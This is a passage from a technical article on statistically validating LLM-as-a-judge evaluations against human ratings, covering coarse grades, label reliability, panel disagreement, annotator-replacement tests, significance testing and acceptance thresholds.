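Moss and Grønneberg also worked out what can be inferred from the grades without assuming joint normality. If the hidden variables can have any distribution, their correlation can be anything between −1 and 1. If each variable is normal but their joint distribution is unknown, the range is narrower, though still wide with ten grades. For the 100 answers, their formulas give a range from about −0.3 to 0.94, before allowing for sampling error. The bottom of that range is hard to believe, since it requires the judge to prefer the worse answers within every cell of the table. Even so, narrowing the range to the single value of 0.59 depends on assuming joint normality.

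Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. In *smartcor*'s simulations with five grades, the median estimate stayed within about 0.01 of the true value for several skewed and heavy-tailed distributions, but was up to 0.10 too high for a lopsided mixture. Welz and colleagues are more worried. They report that many older simulations seemed to show robustness only because their "non-normal" data, once cut into grades, were indistinguishable from normal data. They also show that a few careless responses can distort the estimate. In a personality survey, some correlations changed by as much as 0.3 when they gave less weight to responses that fitted the model badly.

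### Is there a hidden quality to recover?

Statisticians have argued since the early twentieth century about whether to treat grades as measures of something continuous. Karl Pearson invented tetrachoric correlation, the two-grade version of polychoric correlation, and applied it to records of whether smallpox patients were vaccinated and whether they survived. His former student Udny Yule objected that the dead were "all equally dead", as Ekström (2011) recounts in *The Phi-coefficient, the Tetrachoric Correlation Coefficient, and the Pearson-Yule Debate*. Pearson and his colleague David Heron replied that death and recovery were measures of the severity of the attack, which was continuous.

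For Pearson's smallpox table, the tetrachoric correlation is 0.6. The ordinary Pearson correlation, called phi when both variables have two values, is 0.3. In *On the Methods of Measuring Association Between Two Attributes* (1912), Yule defended his own coefficient, Q, which equals gamma for a two-by-two table and is 0.80 here. Q doesn't change if a hospital treats a larger share of its patients while the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients stay the same. Likewise, adding extra faulty answers to a validation sample would change phi but not Q, provided the judge's error rates stay the same.

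Ekström tries to settle the dispute by proving that, for fixed row and column totals, every value of phi corresponds to exactly one tetrachoric correlation. So if two judges fail the same number of answers in the same validation sample, both coefficients rank them the same way. This result helps with comparing judges, but it doesn't determine whether a single judge's association is 0.3 or 0.6.

A continuous scale plausibly underlies labels for the clarity of a summary, since "adequate" clearly covers better and worse summaries. This is much less plausible for labels that record whether a legal argument cites a case that doesn't exist, and Yule's objection seems right there. An overall quality grade is harder to classify. It may combine accuracy, style and completeness, and if people weigh these differently, their grades don't mark ranges on a single shared scale.

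### Order within a grade

Even if a continuous quality exists, the labels don't record the order of answers within a grade. Consider three judges with untied scores, none of which ever puts an answer above one with a better human label. They differ only in how they order answers that share a label. With labels split 20/50/30, as in the example, a large sample gives:

| Order within each grade | Rho with the labels | Rho with hidden quality |
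|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Random | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Reversed | 0.92 | 0.68 |

Within each grade (poor, adequate or good), these three judges give the same set of scores, so their validation data are identical. Every coefficient calculated from scores and labels, including the polyserial correlation, must therefore be the same for all three. A correction for coarse grades can estimate how well a judge orders answers within a grade only by assuming that it does so about as well as it orders them across grades.

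This matters most when the models being compared are good. In the worked example, the 30 good answers form 435 pairs, and the labels don't show which answer in any pair is better. If two models both write mostly good answers, the choice between them may depend on differences among good answers. The judge's correlation may come from separating good answers from poor answers, which neither model writes often.

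Adding more coarse ratings doesn't always help. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) considers whether errors in reference labels are correlated with errors that several judges share, such as those caused by favoring long answers. When every score is a grade, the same observed correlations can fit an error correlation of either 0.30 or 0.80, and adding more sets of graded reference labels doesn't show which is correct.

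### Ways to get finer labels

Aguinis and colleagues argue that it is better to collect finer data than to correct coarse data afterwards. The simplest way to do this is to offer more grades. Going from three equal grades to five raises the shrinkage factor from 0.89 to 0.94 and separates some answers that used to share a grade. But extra grades add noise when people can't use the finer distinctions properly. A review summarized in *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale* found that two or three options carry too little information and that more than nine aren't worthwhile.

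The best evidence comes from questionnaires in which people describe themselves. In *How continuous is continuous enough?* (Yang, Sung and Chou, 2026), 3,434 students answered questions about career interests in ten formats, from five options to a continuous line. Reliability generally rose with the number of options, though more slowly after seven or eight, and was highest for the 101-point scale and the line. In *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales*, reliability was 0.64 to 0.67 with four options and 0.72 to 0.82 with eleven. But Aguinis and colleagues cite older experiments in which the number of options made little difference. Reliability also misses part of the benefit of more options, because two raters who both give a 4 to a weak answer and a 4 to a strong one agree perfectly, even though their grades don't distinguish the answers.

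Evidence on rating model outputs is more limited. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people rated language output more consistently on fine scales than on coarse ones. In its own experiment, 12 graduate students and six language models scored 150 items on three scales. Agreement between the average human and average model scores was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. Raters could use fractions on all three, so the experiment compares numerical ranges and doesn't show the effect of coarseness. The results are still a reason to pilot a scale before assuming that a longer one is better.

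Averaging several raters' grades can also recover fine differences, but only because raters are inconsistent. Aguinis and colleagues give an example in which true scores of 4.4 and 3.7 both become a 4 on a five-point scale. If every rater rounds accurately, averaging a hundred of them still gives 4.00 for both. If instead each rater's impression varies around the true score with a standard deviation of 0.5, some ratings cross the cut-offs between grades, and the long-run averages are 4.38 and 3.70. Using several raters also multiplies the cost of every label.

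In pairwise comparison, a person sees two answers and chooses the better one. This can separate answers that would both get the top grade. Comparing all 30 good answers with each other would take 435 judgments. Sorting them efficiently would take at least 108 in the worst case, if people never contradicted themselves. Comparisons don't show whether either answer is good enough to use, so some grades are still necessary when there is a pass mark.

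Choosing between two models doesn't require a full ranking. People can pick the better of the two models' answers to each prompt, and researchers can then check how often the judge picks the same one. This puts the human effort into the differences the judge has to detect, including those between two good answers.

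## Disagreement among labellers, and whose labels they are

Two careful people often grade the same answer differently. One of them may have missed an error, or may grade more harshly when tired. No judge can predict such accidents, so even a perfect judge's correlation with the labels stays below 1. Researchers can estimate how far below if several people label the same answers. The choice of labellers also matters, because another group might grade the same answers quite differently.

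### The ceiling set by noisy labels

Suppose an endless supply of equivalent raters, with the same background and instructions, graded an answer. Call their average grade T. A single rater's label Y differs from T by an error E:

Y = T + E

If the errors have nothing to do with the judge's score J, the covariance of J with Y is the same as its covariance with T. But the errors make the labels vary more than T does. Reliability is the share of the labels' variance that comes from T:

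reliability = Var(T) / Var(Y)

Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations then gives

corr(J, Y) = corr(J, T) × √reliability

For a perfect judge, corr(J, T) is 1, so its correlation with the labels is the square root of the labels' reliability. This sets a ceiling of 0.77 when the reliability is 0.6.

Turning the formula round gives the correction for attenuation, which estimates how well the judge would correlate with the average label of a very large panel:

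corr(J, T) = corr(J, Y) / √reliability

If the human labels in the worked example have a reliability of 0.6, the judge's 0.48 becomes 0.48 / 0.775, or about 0.62. (The formula is exact for Pearson's correlation and approximate for rho. When raters are inconsistent, it also undoes most of the shrinkage from coarse grades, so dividing by that factor as well would count part of the loss twice.)

The simplest way to estimate reliability is to have two people label the same answers independently. Their labels share T and have unrelated errors, so the correlation between the labels equals the reliability. A judge can therefore correlate more strongly with a rater than two raters do with each other. If two raters correlate at 0.6, a perfect judge would correlate at 0.77 with either of them. A judge that reaches 0.65 tracks the consensus better than a single rater does, but is well short of the 0.77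 maximum.

Averaging several raters raises the ceiling. The average of k independent labels still contains all of T, but the variance of its error is k times smaller. If R₁ is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average is given by the Spearman–Brown formula:

Rₖ = k × R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × R₁)

The square root of Rₖ is the highest correlation a judge can expect with the average label:

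| Reliability of one rater | One rater | Three raters | Five raters | Ten raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Most of the gain comes from the second and third raters. The formula assumes raters work separately. If they discuss the answers or see each other's grades, they may share errors, which averaging can't remove.

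### Why the corrected value is less certain

The correction makes the correlation larger without adding any information about the judge. In the worked example, it multiplies the estimate and both ends of the 95% interval by the same factor, so the interval widens from roughly 0.3 to 0.6 to roughly 0.4 to 0.8.

Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the reliability as known. If the 0.6 came from two raters labelling the same 100 answers, its 95% interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.71. Correcting the judge's 0.48 would give 0.71 with the lowest reliability in that range and 0.57 with the highest. In small samples the corrected value can exceed 1, for example if the observed correlation is 0.80 and the estimated reliability is 0.6. Reporting the raw correlation, the reliability and the corrected value together is safer. The correction is unnecessary for comparing two judges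 on the same labels, because it divides both correlations by the same number.

### When some items are noisier than others

The Spearman–Brown formula treats every item as equally noisy and gives each the same number of raters. Real datasets often break both rules. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives a ceiling that allows for this. Take the variance of the ratings within each item and divide it by that item's number of ratings, which gives the noise in the item's average. Then average the result over all items and call it N. If V is the variance of the items' average ratings, the ceiling is

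rho-Perfect = √((V − N) / V)

An item with ratings of 2, 3 and 4 has a variance of 1, so it contributes 1/3 to the average, while an item with three identical ratings contributes nothing. If N is 0.2 and V is 0.8, the ceiling is √(0.6 / 0.8), or 0.87. Despite its name, rho-Perfect is a ceiling for Pearson's correlation.

Checking the formula directly would require datasets rated by two separate groups, and Cumlin knew of no public ones, so the paper splits the raters of four existing datasets in half. The square of the ceiling, calculated from one half, should match the correlation between the two halves. The squared ceiling was 0.798 and the actual correlation 0.801 on 4,974 speech clips, and 0.734 and 0.728 on 1,349 films. The worst match was 0.258 against 0.297, on another speech dataset. A standard reliability measure that assumes equal numbers of ratings gave about 0.90 for the films,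 which is far too high, probably because some films had five ratings and others had hundreds.

Cumlin also uses the ceiling to examine a model that predicts speech quality. Over all 2,500 clips in a test set, the model's correlation with human ratings was 0.873 and the ceiling was 0.954. On clips with bursts of distortion, the correlation fell to 0.392, but the ceiling fell only to 0.701. Noisy ratings therefore explain part of the drop, and the model is also worse on those clips.

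The paper recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each. A validation sample with one label per answer can't provide this estimate. With very noisy ratings and few items, N can exceed V, which leaves the ceiling undefined.

### One judge and two panels

Reliability describes how consistently a group of raters grades. Consistent grades may not measure what the researcher wants to know. If every rater rewards long answers, that preference becomes part of T, and the labels may still be very reliable.

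Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, provides a striking example from SummEval, a dataset of 1,600 news summaries that 16 systems wrote about 100 articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria, following the same instructions. SummEval's creators had already noticed that the two panels' average ratings hardly correlated, and they used the experts' ratings. Narayanan examined what this means for a judge, using Qwen2.5 models of six sizes. These are the Pearson correlations for the largest, with 32 billion parameters:

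| Criterion | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The same scores on the same summaries would look like a fairly successful validation against one panel's labels and a complete failure against the other's. The 95% interval for the difference between panels excludes zero on every criterion.

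Noise in the labels doesn't explain the gap between the judge's correlation with the experts and its correlation with the crowdworkers. Depending on the criterion, the reliability of the crowdworkers' average is 0.82 to 0.83 and that of the experts' is 0.71 to 0.96. Correcting for attenuation raises the judge's correlation with the experts on coherence from 0.57 to 0.64 and leaves its correlation with the crowdworkers at 0.03. A weak judge doesn't explain the gap either, since the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest model to 0.55 for the largest, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.053. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's did.

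Narayanan then measured how much of the variation in each panel's ratings depends on which system wrote the summary. The share was 18% to 34% for the experts and about 1% for the crowdworkers, which is what chance would produce. The article being summarized accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, more than the 6% expected by chance. The crowdworkers' ratings are therefore useless for ranking the 16 systems. Researchers can run this check on any dataset that has labels for several systems and records which system produced each output.

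The study doesn't identify the cause. The panels differed in procedure as well as expertise. The experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's first scores before the second. Their chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between the rounds, so part of their reliability may come from influencing one another. Narayanan rules out the possibility that summary length explains the crowdworkers' ratings, or that a general impression of quality carried over from one criterion to another.

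Another possibility is a data error. If the released crowd ratings had been attached to the wrong summaries of the right articles, the crowdworkers would still agree with each other, and their ratings would still vary by article but not by system. Measuring reliability would not detect this error, just as it would not detect a real difference in judgment. The paper's data checks would also miss it, because they count the ratings and reproduce published agreement figures, and neither result depends on which summary a set of ratings belongs to.

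The result comes from one dataset, one family of models and one prompt template, and it doesn't show that the experts are right. It is also hard to repeat, because only SummEval, of the 13 resources for validating judges that Narayanan audited, had everything needed to compare two panels item by item. But earlier research in machine translation also found that professional translators and crowdworkers ranked systems differently. A paper that reports a judge's correlation with "human ratings" should therefore describe who the raters were and how they worked.

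### Separating clear items from contested ones

Disagreement within a single panel raises a different problem, because one overall number mixes items the raters agree on with items they don't. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) recommend in *Beyond correlation* splitting the items by how many raters chose the majority label, or the median when the labels are ordered grades, and evaluating the judge separately in each group.

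They tried this on MNLI, a dataset in which five people decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The judge was Claude 3 Sonnet, and the measure was Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that works with any number of raters:

| Items | Share of items | People with each other | Judge with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
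| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| At most three agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Elangovan and colleagues find that where the answer is clear, the judge agrees with people much less than people agree with each other. Contested items hide this gap, they argue, so the judge seems to match human agreement when all items are counted together. They also show that even a judge giving random labels can seem to agree reasonably well with people if enough items are contested, because when two people disagree on a yes/no question, any answer matches one of them.

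The warning is useful, but the comparison with human agreement is not entirely fair. Alpha is 1.00 in the unanimous group because the group was chosen for unanimity, so no judge could do better. The 0.70 describes agreement between individuals, while the 0.72 compares the judge with a majority of five, which is a more reliable target. A judge should agree with a majority more than two individuals agree with each other, for the same reason that averaging raters raises the ceiling. The 0.83 is more informative because it shows that the judge makes a substantial number of mistakes on questions that people find clear.

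Measuring a judge separately on items where labellers agree and items where they disagree requires at least three labels per item and a large sample. On SummEval's relevance criterion, all three experts agreed on only 14% of the summaries. At that rate, a validation sample of 100 answers would contain about 14 with unanimous labels. Rho between Mistral Large and the experts was 0.71 on the unanimous summaries, 0.54 on all summaries and 0.42 on those where the experts disagreed most. Part of that difference could arise because people tend to agree more on extreme ratings, so the unanimous summaries may vary more in quality, and a wider spread of quality raises a correlation by itself.

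For contested items that are matters of taste, Elangovan and colleagues propose grouping the items by their median human rating, then comparing the distribution of all the human ratings in each group with the distribution of the judge's ratings. They measure the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical. This method doesn't assume that each item has a single right grade. But a judge can match the human distribution within a group while giving the high and low ratings to the wrong items, so Elangovan and colleagues recommend the method only as a supplement.

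### Letting raters accept more than one grade

Some disagreement arises because the form allows only one answer. A rater may think a comment could reasonably count as toxic or harmless, but has to choose one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where more than one rating is reasonable.

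Suppose 30% of raters call a comment toxic when they must answer yes or no. Perhaps those 30% are sure it is toxic and the rest are sure it isn't. Or perhaps 60% find both answers reasonable and half of them choose yes, while the other 40% are sure it isn't toxic. The yes-or-no answers are the same in both cases, but a website that removes comments when at least half of raters find "toxic" a reasonable answer should keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second.

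Guerdan and colleagues instead ask people and the judge to mark every reasonable rating for an item, and call the marked ratings a response set. For each item, they calculate the share of people who accept each rating and compare those shares with the judge's, for example by averaging the squared differences. This avoids penalising a judge merely because, when forced to choose a single rating, it resolves doubtful cases differently from people.

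Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, validation with forced choices sometimes selected a much worse judge than validation with response sets, with performance up to 31% lower. The researchers looked at using judges to filter content and to estimate how often a model's outputs have some property, such as toxicity.

The method needs new labels, because most existing datasets record only forced choices. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, derives a way to convert one kind of label into the other. The conversion requires knowing how often raters make careless errors and how they choose when several ratings seem reasonable, and the model assumes that all raters behave alike in both respects. A simpler remedy for yes/no questions is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

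Response sets also make ranking harder. If people accept both "adequate" and "good" for one answer and only "good" for another, the second is probably better, but many pairs will be less clear. The method therefore works better for deciding whether an output passes a threshold than for calculating the rank correlations that most papers report.

### Comparing the judge with a single rater

A ceiling shows how far a judge is from perfect, but many researchers want to know whether it could replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that leads to a yes or no. It works as follows:

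1. Set aside one rater. On each item, measure how closely that person's label matches the remaining raters' labels, and do the same for the judge.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly greater than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects the lower cost of using a judge.
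4. Repeat this for every rater, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The test requires at least three people to label the same items, and it usually requires 50 to 100 items. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge can pass even if an expert is closer to the other experts more often than the judge is, as long as the gap is reliably below 20 percentage points.

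Whether a model passes depends heavily on that allowance. Calderon and colleagues found that with ε above 0.3 the models they examined passed on nearly every dataset, and with ε below 0.05 they failed on nearly every one. At the recommended values, none of six models passed on SummEval or MT-Bench with basic instructions, although GPT-4o's Pearson correlation with the SummEval experts was 0.54. Adding four graded examples to the instructions let two models pass on SummEval.

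A judge can also pass without being able to rank anything. On SummEval's consistency criterion, the experts gave 89% of the summaries a 5. Mistral 7B also gave mostly 5s and passed on that criterion, though its correlation with the experts across all four criteria was only 0.12. Even a judge that gave every summary a 5 would pass with an allowance of 0.2, because an expert could beat it only on the summaries that expert had graded differently, about 11% on average. The authors suggest giving more weight to rare labels in such cases, or running the test on ranks when order is what matters.

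*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that the same people label every item. The test repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and compares agreement in this mixed panel with agreement among the three people. The judge passes if disagreement, defined as 1 minus Krippendorff's alpha, reliably rises by less than 10%. For example, if the people have an alpha of 0.60, the mixed panel's alpha must stay above 0.56. Because alpha corrects for chance, a judge should no longer be able to pass by always giving the most common grade.

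With a standard prompt, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed, and about 100 items were often enough. One image dataset had known correct labels, which allowed a direct check. On that dataset, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

Both tests measure the judge against the people on the panel. If they are poor raters, passing means little. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that answered at random could pass when human agreement was below 0.1, so they recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Neither test can detect errors that the judge shares with the raters. A panel like SummEval's crowdworkers would easily meet the agreement requirement, and the test would then measure whether a judge can stand in for one of them, whether or not they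 are rating the intended quality.

A model can also pass the test overall and still disagree with a smaller group of raters. Omar and colleagues used a dataset of conversations that people had rated for safety. Four models passed when the raters were drawn from the whole pool. When they ran the test separately in 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only one of the four passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

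## What a p-value says and what the size of a correlation says

Papers that validate a judge often report "p < 0.001" beside the correlation, but this adds little because the p-value follows from the correlation and the number of items. The usual null hypothesis is that the judge's scores are unrelated to the human labels. A small p-value is evidence against that hypothesis, but the relationship can still be far too weak for the judge to be useful.

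If a judge's scores are unrelated to the labels, its rho varies from sample to sample around zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. With 100 items that is 0.10, so about 95% of samples give a rho between −0.20 and 0.20. Any rho above about 0.20 is therefore significant at the 5% level. The threshold is 0.31 with 40 items, 0.14 with 200 and 0.04 with 2,000. The worked example's rho of 0.48 is 4.8 standard deviations from zero, which gives a p-value of about two in a million.

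The two-in-a-million figure assumes that the judge is unrelated to the human labels, so it isn't the probability that the judge is useless. That assumption is also implausible, because even a judge that only marked down empty or off-topic answers would probably have a population rho above zero.

With enough items, almost any judge's correlation with human labels will be significantly different from zero. Han and colleagues had 1,994 labelled answers, so any correlation above about 0.04 was significant. Of their 54 judges, 53 had correlations between 0.61 and 0.88, and the other had one close to zero. All 53 would have passed a test against zero, but only 27 met the study's own criteria.

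### Significant and very weak

Ge, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks*, report a judge that is significantly related to human preferences and still hardly tracks them. They built a benchmark from image requests that people had shared on social media. Five raters ranked the outputs of eight image generators on 200 of the requests, and the researchers merged the five rankings into a consensus. They then compared it with the scores of three judges:

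| Judge | Tau-b | p-value | Pairs in the same order as the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.117 | 0.0036 | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.083 | 0.0199 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.045 | 0.1327 | 52% |

The last column can be calculated from tau-b if the rankings have no ties, which is roughly true here because the researchers broke the judges' ties at random. Tossing a coin would give 50%. GPT-4o's p-value of 0.0036 is good evidence that it does better than chance, but its 56% is only 6 percentage points higher.

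Noisy labels explain only a small part of GPT-4o's low correlation. The raters' coefficient of concordance, which is 1 when all raters give the same ranking, was 0.49. For five raters, that corresponds to an average rho of (5 × 0.49 − 1) / 4, or 0.36, between any two of them. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the consensus of five such raters has a reliability of about 0.74, so a perfect judge could reach a rho of about 0.86 with it. GPT-4o's tau-b of 0.117 corresponds to a rho of about 0.18, because rho is about one and a half times tau when an association is weak.

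Ge and colleagues accurately describe the correlation as weak but significant, and say that better judges may be needed. They still rank the eight generators by a majority vote of the three judges. The vote can cancel errors that the judges make independently, but the judges' scores correlated with each other at 0.48 to 0.63, so they may make many of the same errors.

### How ties change the test

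Ties reduce the spread of the ranks, so an unrelated judge's tau-a or uncorrected rho strays less far from zero. Pohle and colleagues derived the exact large-sample variances, which statisticians had previously known only for data without ties. They depend on the double-tie probability, ζ₂, the chance that three random items share a grade. Write A for 1 − ζ₂ on the human side and B for 1 − ζ₂ on the judge's side. If the two sides are independent,

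variance of uncorrected rho = A × B / n

variance of tau-a = (4/9) × A × B / n

variance of the grade correlation = 1 / n

The tie correction in the grade correlation cancels A and B. Tau-b and gamma have larger variances than tau-a because their denominators are smaller.

In the worked example, A is 0.84 and B is 0.87. For 100 answers the formulas give:

| Coefficient | Value | Standard deviation if unrelated | Smallest significant value | Standard deviations from zero |
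|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau-a | 0.28 | 0.057 | 0.11 | 5.0 |
| uncorrected rho | 0.41 | 0.085 | 0.17 | 4.8 |
| tau-b | 0.44 | 0.090 | 0.18 | 4.9 |
| rho (grade correlation) | 0.48 | 0.100 | 0.20 | 4.8 |
| gamma | 0.65 | 0.142 | 0.28 | 4.6 |

The five coefficients range from 0.28 to 0.65, but dividing each by its own standard deviation gives nearly the same value. Choosing gamma therefore makes the association look stronger but adds no evidence for it. Pohle and colleagues found the same pattern in counts of two plant species on 100 plots of Trinidadian rain forest. The rank coefficients ranged from 0.12 for tau-a to 0.30 for gamma, while the p-values from the tests of independence were all between 0.02 and 0.04.

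Using the variance for untied data, 4/(9n), can make significance tests badly wrong when there are ties. With the example's grades, an unrelated judge would get a "significant" tau-b about 15% of the time instead of 5%, and a "significant" gamma about 36% of the time. For tau-a, the formula makes the test too strict. Suppose 90% of the human labels are the same and the judge's scores have no ties, so that tau-a can't exceed 0.18. With 100 items, a tau-a of 0.07 is significant, but the formula for untied data would require 0.13.

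Shuffling the judge's grades among the answers avoids the problem, because every shuffle keeps the same ties. The large-sample formulas are also fairly accurate. In simulations by Pohle and colleagues, the tests based on rank correlations produced false positives at close to the intended rate, though tau-a produced slightly too many with 50 items.

### Testing against a minimum

A more useful null hypothesis is that the judge's correlation is no higher than the lowest value the researcher would accept. The test statistic Pohle and colleagues give works for any such value:

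√n × (observed coefficient − minimum) / estimated standard deviation

Here the standard deviation has to allow for a real association, so the simple formulas for independence no longer apply. For high correlations, the test is more accurate after the Fisher transformation, which stretches the scale near 1:

z(r) = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

Suppose the minimum is 0.6. Its transformed value is 0.693. With 100 items, the transformed rho has a standard deviation of about 0.11, and a one-sided test at the 5% level requires the observed value to be 1.645 standard deviations above the minimum. That is 0.693 + 0.18, or about 0.87, which corresponds to a rho of 0.70. To show that the population rho exceeds 0.6, the researcher therefore has to observe about 0.70. Other cases, calculated the same way, are:

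| Minimum acceptable rho | 40 items | 100 items | 400 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

(The figures are approximate, because the standard deviation also depends on ties and on the form of the relationship.)

Some published correlations are significant against a null hypothesis of zero but not against a minimum of 0.6. The study of business advice described earlier had a rho of 0.715 on 40 cases, with p < 0.001 against zero. Against 0.6, the p-value is about 0.13. For the Swiss company-registry study, which had a rho of 0.752 on 40 items, it is about 0.06. Neither result shows that the true rho is below 0.6, but 40 items are too few to establish that it is above. In the worked example, a rho of 0.48 on 100 answers is enough to show that the true rho exceeds about 0.33.

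A judge that is only just good enough to pass will often fail this test. With a sample of 100 and a minimum of 0.6, a judge whose population rho is exactly 0.70 will pass only about half the time. For an 80% chance of passing, its population rho has to be about 0.75. Anyone using the test should therefore choose the sample size with these chances in mind and set the minimum before seeing the results.

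Software may be one reason papers rarely report more than a test against zero. Pohle and colleagues point out that R's basic correlation test offers a confidence interval for Pearson's correlation, but only a test of independence for rho and tau.

### When the result is not significant

A small validation sample can easily miss a real association. If researchers checked the worked example's judge on 20 answers instead of 100, they would need a rho of about 0.45 for significance. Even if the judge's population rho were 0.48, the sample rho would fall below that threshold more than four times in ten. An observed rho of 0.40 on 20 answers gives a p-value of about 0.08 and is compatible with anything from no association to a rho of about 0.7, so it would not justify calling the judge either useless or validated.

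Ge and colleagues conclude that Qwen "does not correlate significantly" with people and is thus unlikely to be a strong judge. The conclusion is right, but the small size of the correlation supports it, not the lack of significance. The 95% interval for Qwen's tau-b, calculated from the reported p-value, reaches only about 0.10, which rules out a strong association. GPT-4o's correlation was significant, but its interval reaches only about 0.20, so GPT-4o is also unlikely to be a strong judge. The difference in significance doesn't establish that GPT-4o is better than Qwen, which would require testing the difference between their coefficients on the same images.

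Researchers can conclude that a judge is too weak if the upper end of the confidence interval for its correlation lies below the minimum acceptable value. With 100 items and a minimum of 0.6, an observed rho below about 0.48 would be low enough in a one-sided test.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Testing a correlation against a minimum does not determine what that minimum should be. Many researchers take one from a published scale, often without asking what the scale was for.

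Landis and Koch proposed the best-known scale for kappa in 1977. On it, values up to 0.20 are slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. They wanted consistent words for describing how far observers agreed, used neurologists' diagnoses of multiple sclerosis as their example, and acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. They did not intend "substantial" to mean that agreement was high enough for one observer to replace another.

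Krippendorff's 0.8 is a threshold for deciding whether labels are reliable enough to support a conclusion. In content analysis, where people sort texts into categories, he recommended an alpha of at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and treated 0.667 as the lowest limit for tentative ones. He also said that the standard should depend on how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be. In judge validation, his cut-off applies to the reliability of the human labels, not to how closely a judge's ranking must follow them.

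The same alpha can give a different impression depending on which of the two conventions a paper cites. Han and colleagues report an alpha of 0.79 for their annotators and describe it as "substantial agreement and high data quality". By Krippendorff's standard, it falls just short of the 0.80 required for firm conclusions, though a difference of 0.01 hardly matters in practice.

Han and colleagues required a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80. They took this threshold from a 2018 guide for emergency-medicine researchers, in which correlations are "moderate" from 0.30, "strong" from 0.60 and "very strong" from 0.80. This scale doesn't account for the highest correlation the data allow. When 90% of the human labels are the same, a judge that ranks the items perfectly, with no ties, gets a rho of 0.52, which is only "moderate" on the scale.

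They also applied the cut-off to the observed correlations without allowing for sampling error. Llama 3.1 8B passed with 0.800 and Devstral Small failed with 0.796, although the 95% interval around each value extends about 0.016 in each direction. If the whole interval had to lie above 0.80, about 30 judges would have passed instead of 36.

In the end, the cut-off made no difference. Their second step, the comparison of kappas, puts the judge in a group with the three annotators, calculates kappa for every pair, and converts the judge's average into a z-score:

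z = (judge's average kappa with the annotators − annotators' average kappa with each other) / standard deviation of the annotators' kappas

A judge passes if z is above −1. All 27 judges that passed had correlations of at least 0.826, so dropping the first step would not have changed the list.

The second step fits its purpose better, since Han and colleagues wanted to know which models could score answers as a human annotator would. But its cut-off is also a choice, and the number of passing models ranged from 18 to 33 as they varied the allowed z-score between 0.5 and 1.96. A bigger problem is that the standard deviation comes from only three agreement scores, one for each pair of annotators. If all three pairs agree to almost the same degree, the standard deviation will be tiny, and a judge just below them will fail. One erratic annotator would increase it and let weaker judges through.

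### A rule that uses confidence limits

Medicine has a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for an outcome patients care about. Tumour shrinkage, for example, can be measured much sooner than survival. *Surrogatendpunkte in der Onkologie* (2011), a report by Germany's health technology institute, IQWiG, advises the committee that assesses the benefits of new treatments on when a drug's effect on a surrogate counts as evidence of a benefit to patients. It proposes cut-offs for the correlation between a treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the real outcome. Each data point in this correlation is a comparison of treatments in a trial, so a surrogate that predicts which patients live longer can still fall below the cut-offs.

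The cut-offs apply to the ends of the 95% confidence interval. If the lower end is at least 0.85, the surrogate is valid. If the upper end is at most 0.7, it has been shown not to be valid. Otherwise, its validity is unclear. A high correlation counts as proof only if the validation study is highly reliable, which depends partly on whether the researchers gathered the trials systematically and kept to comparable diseases and treatments.

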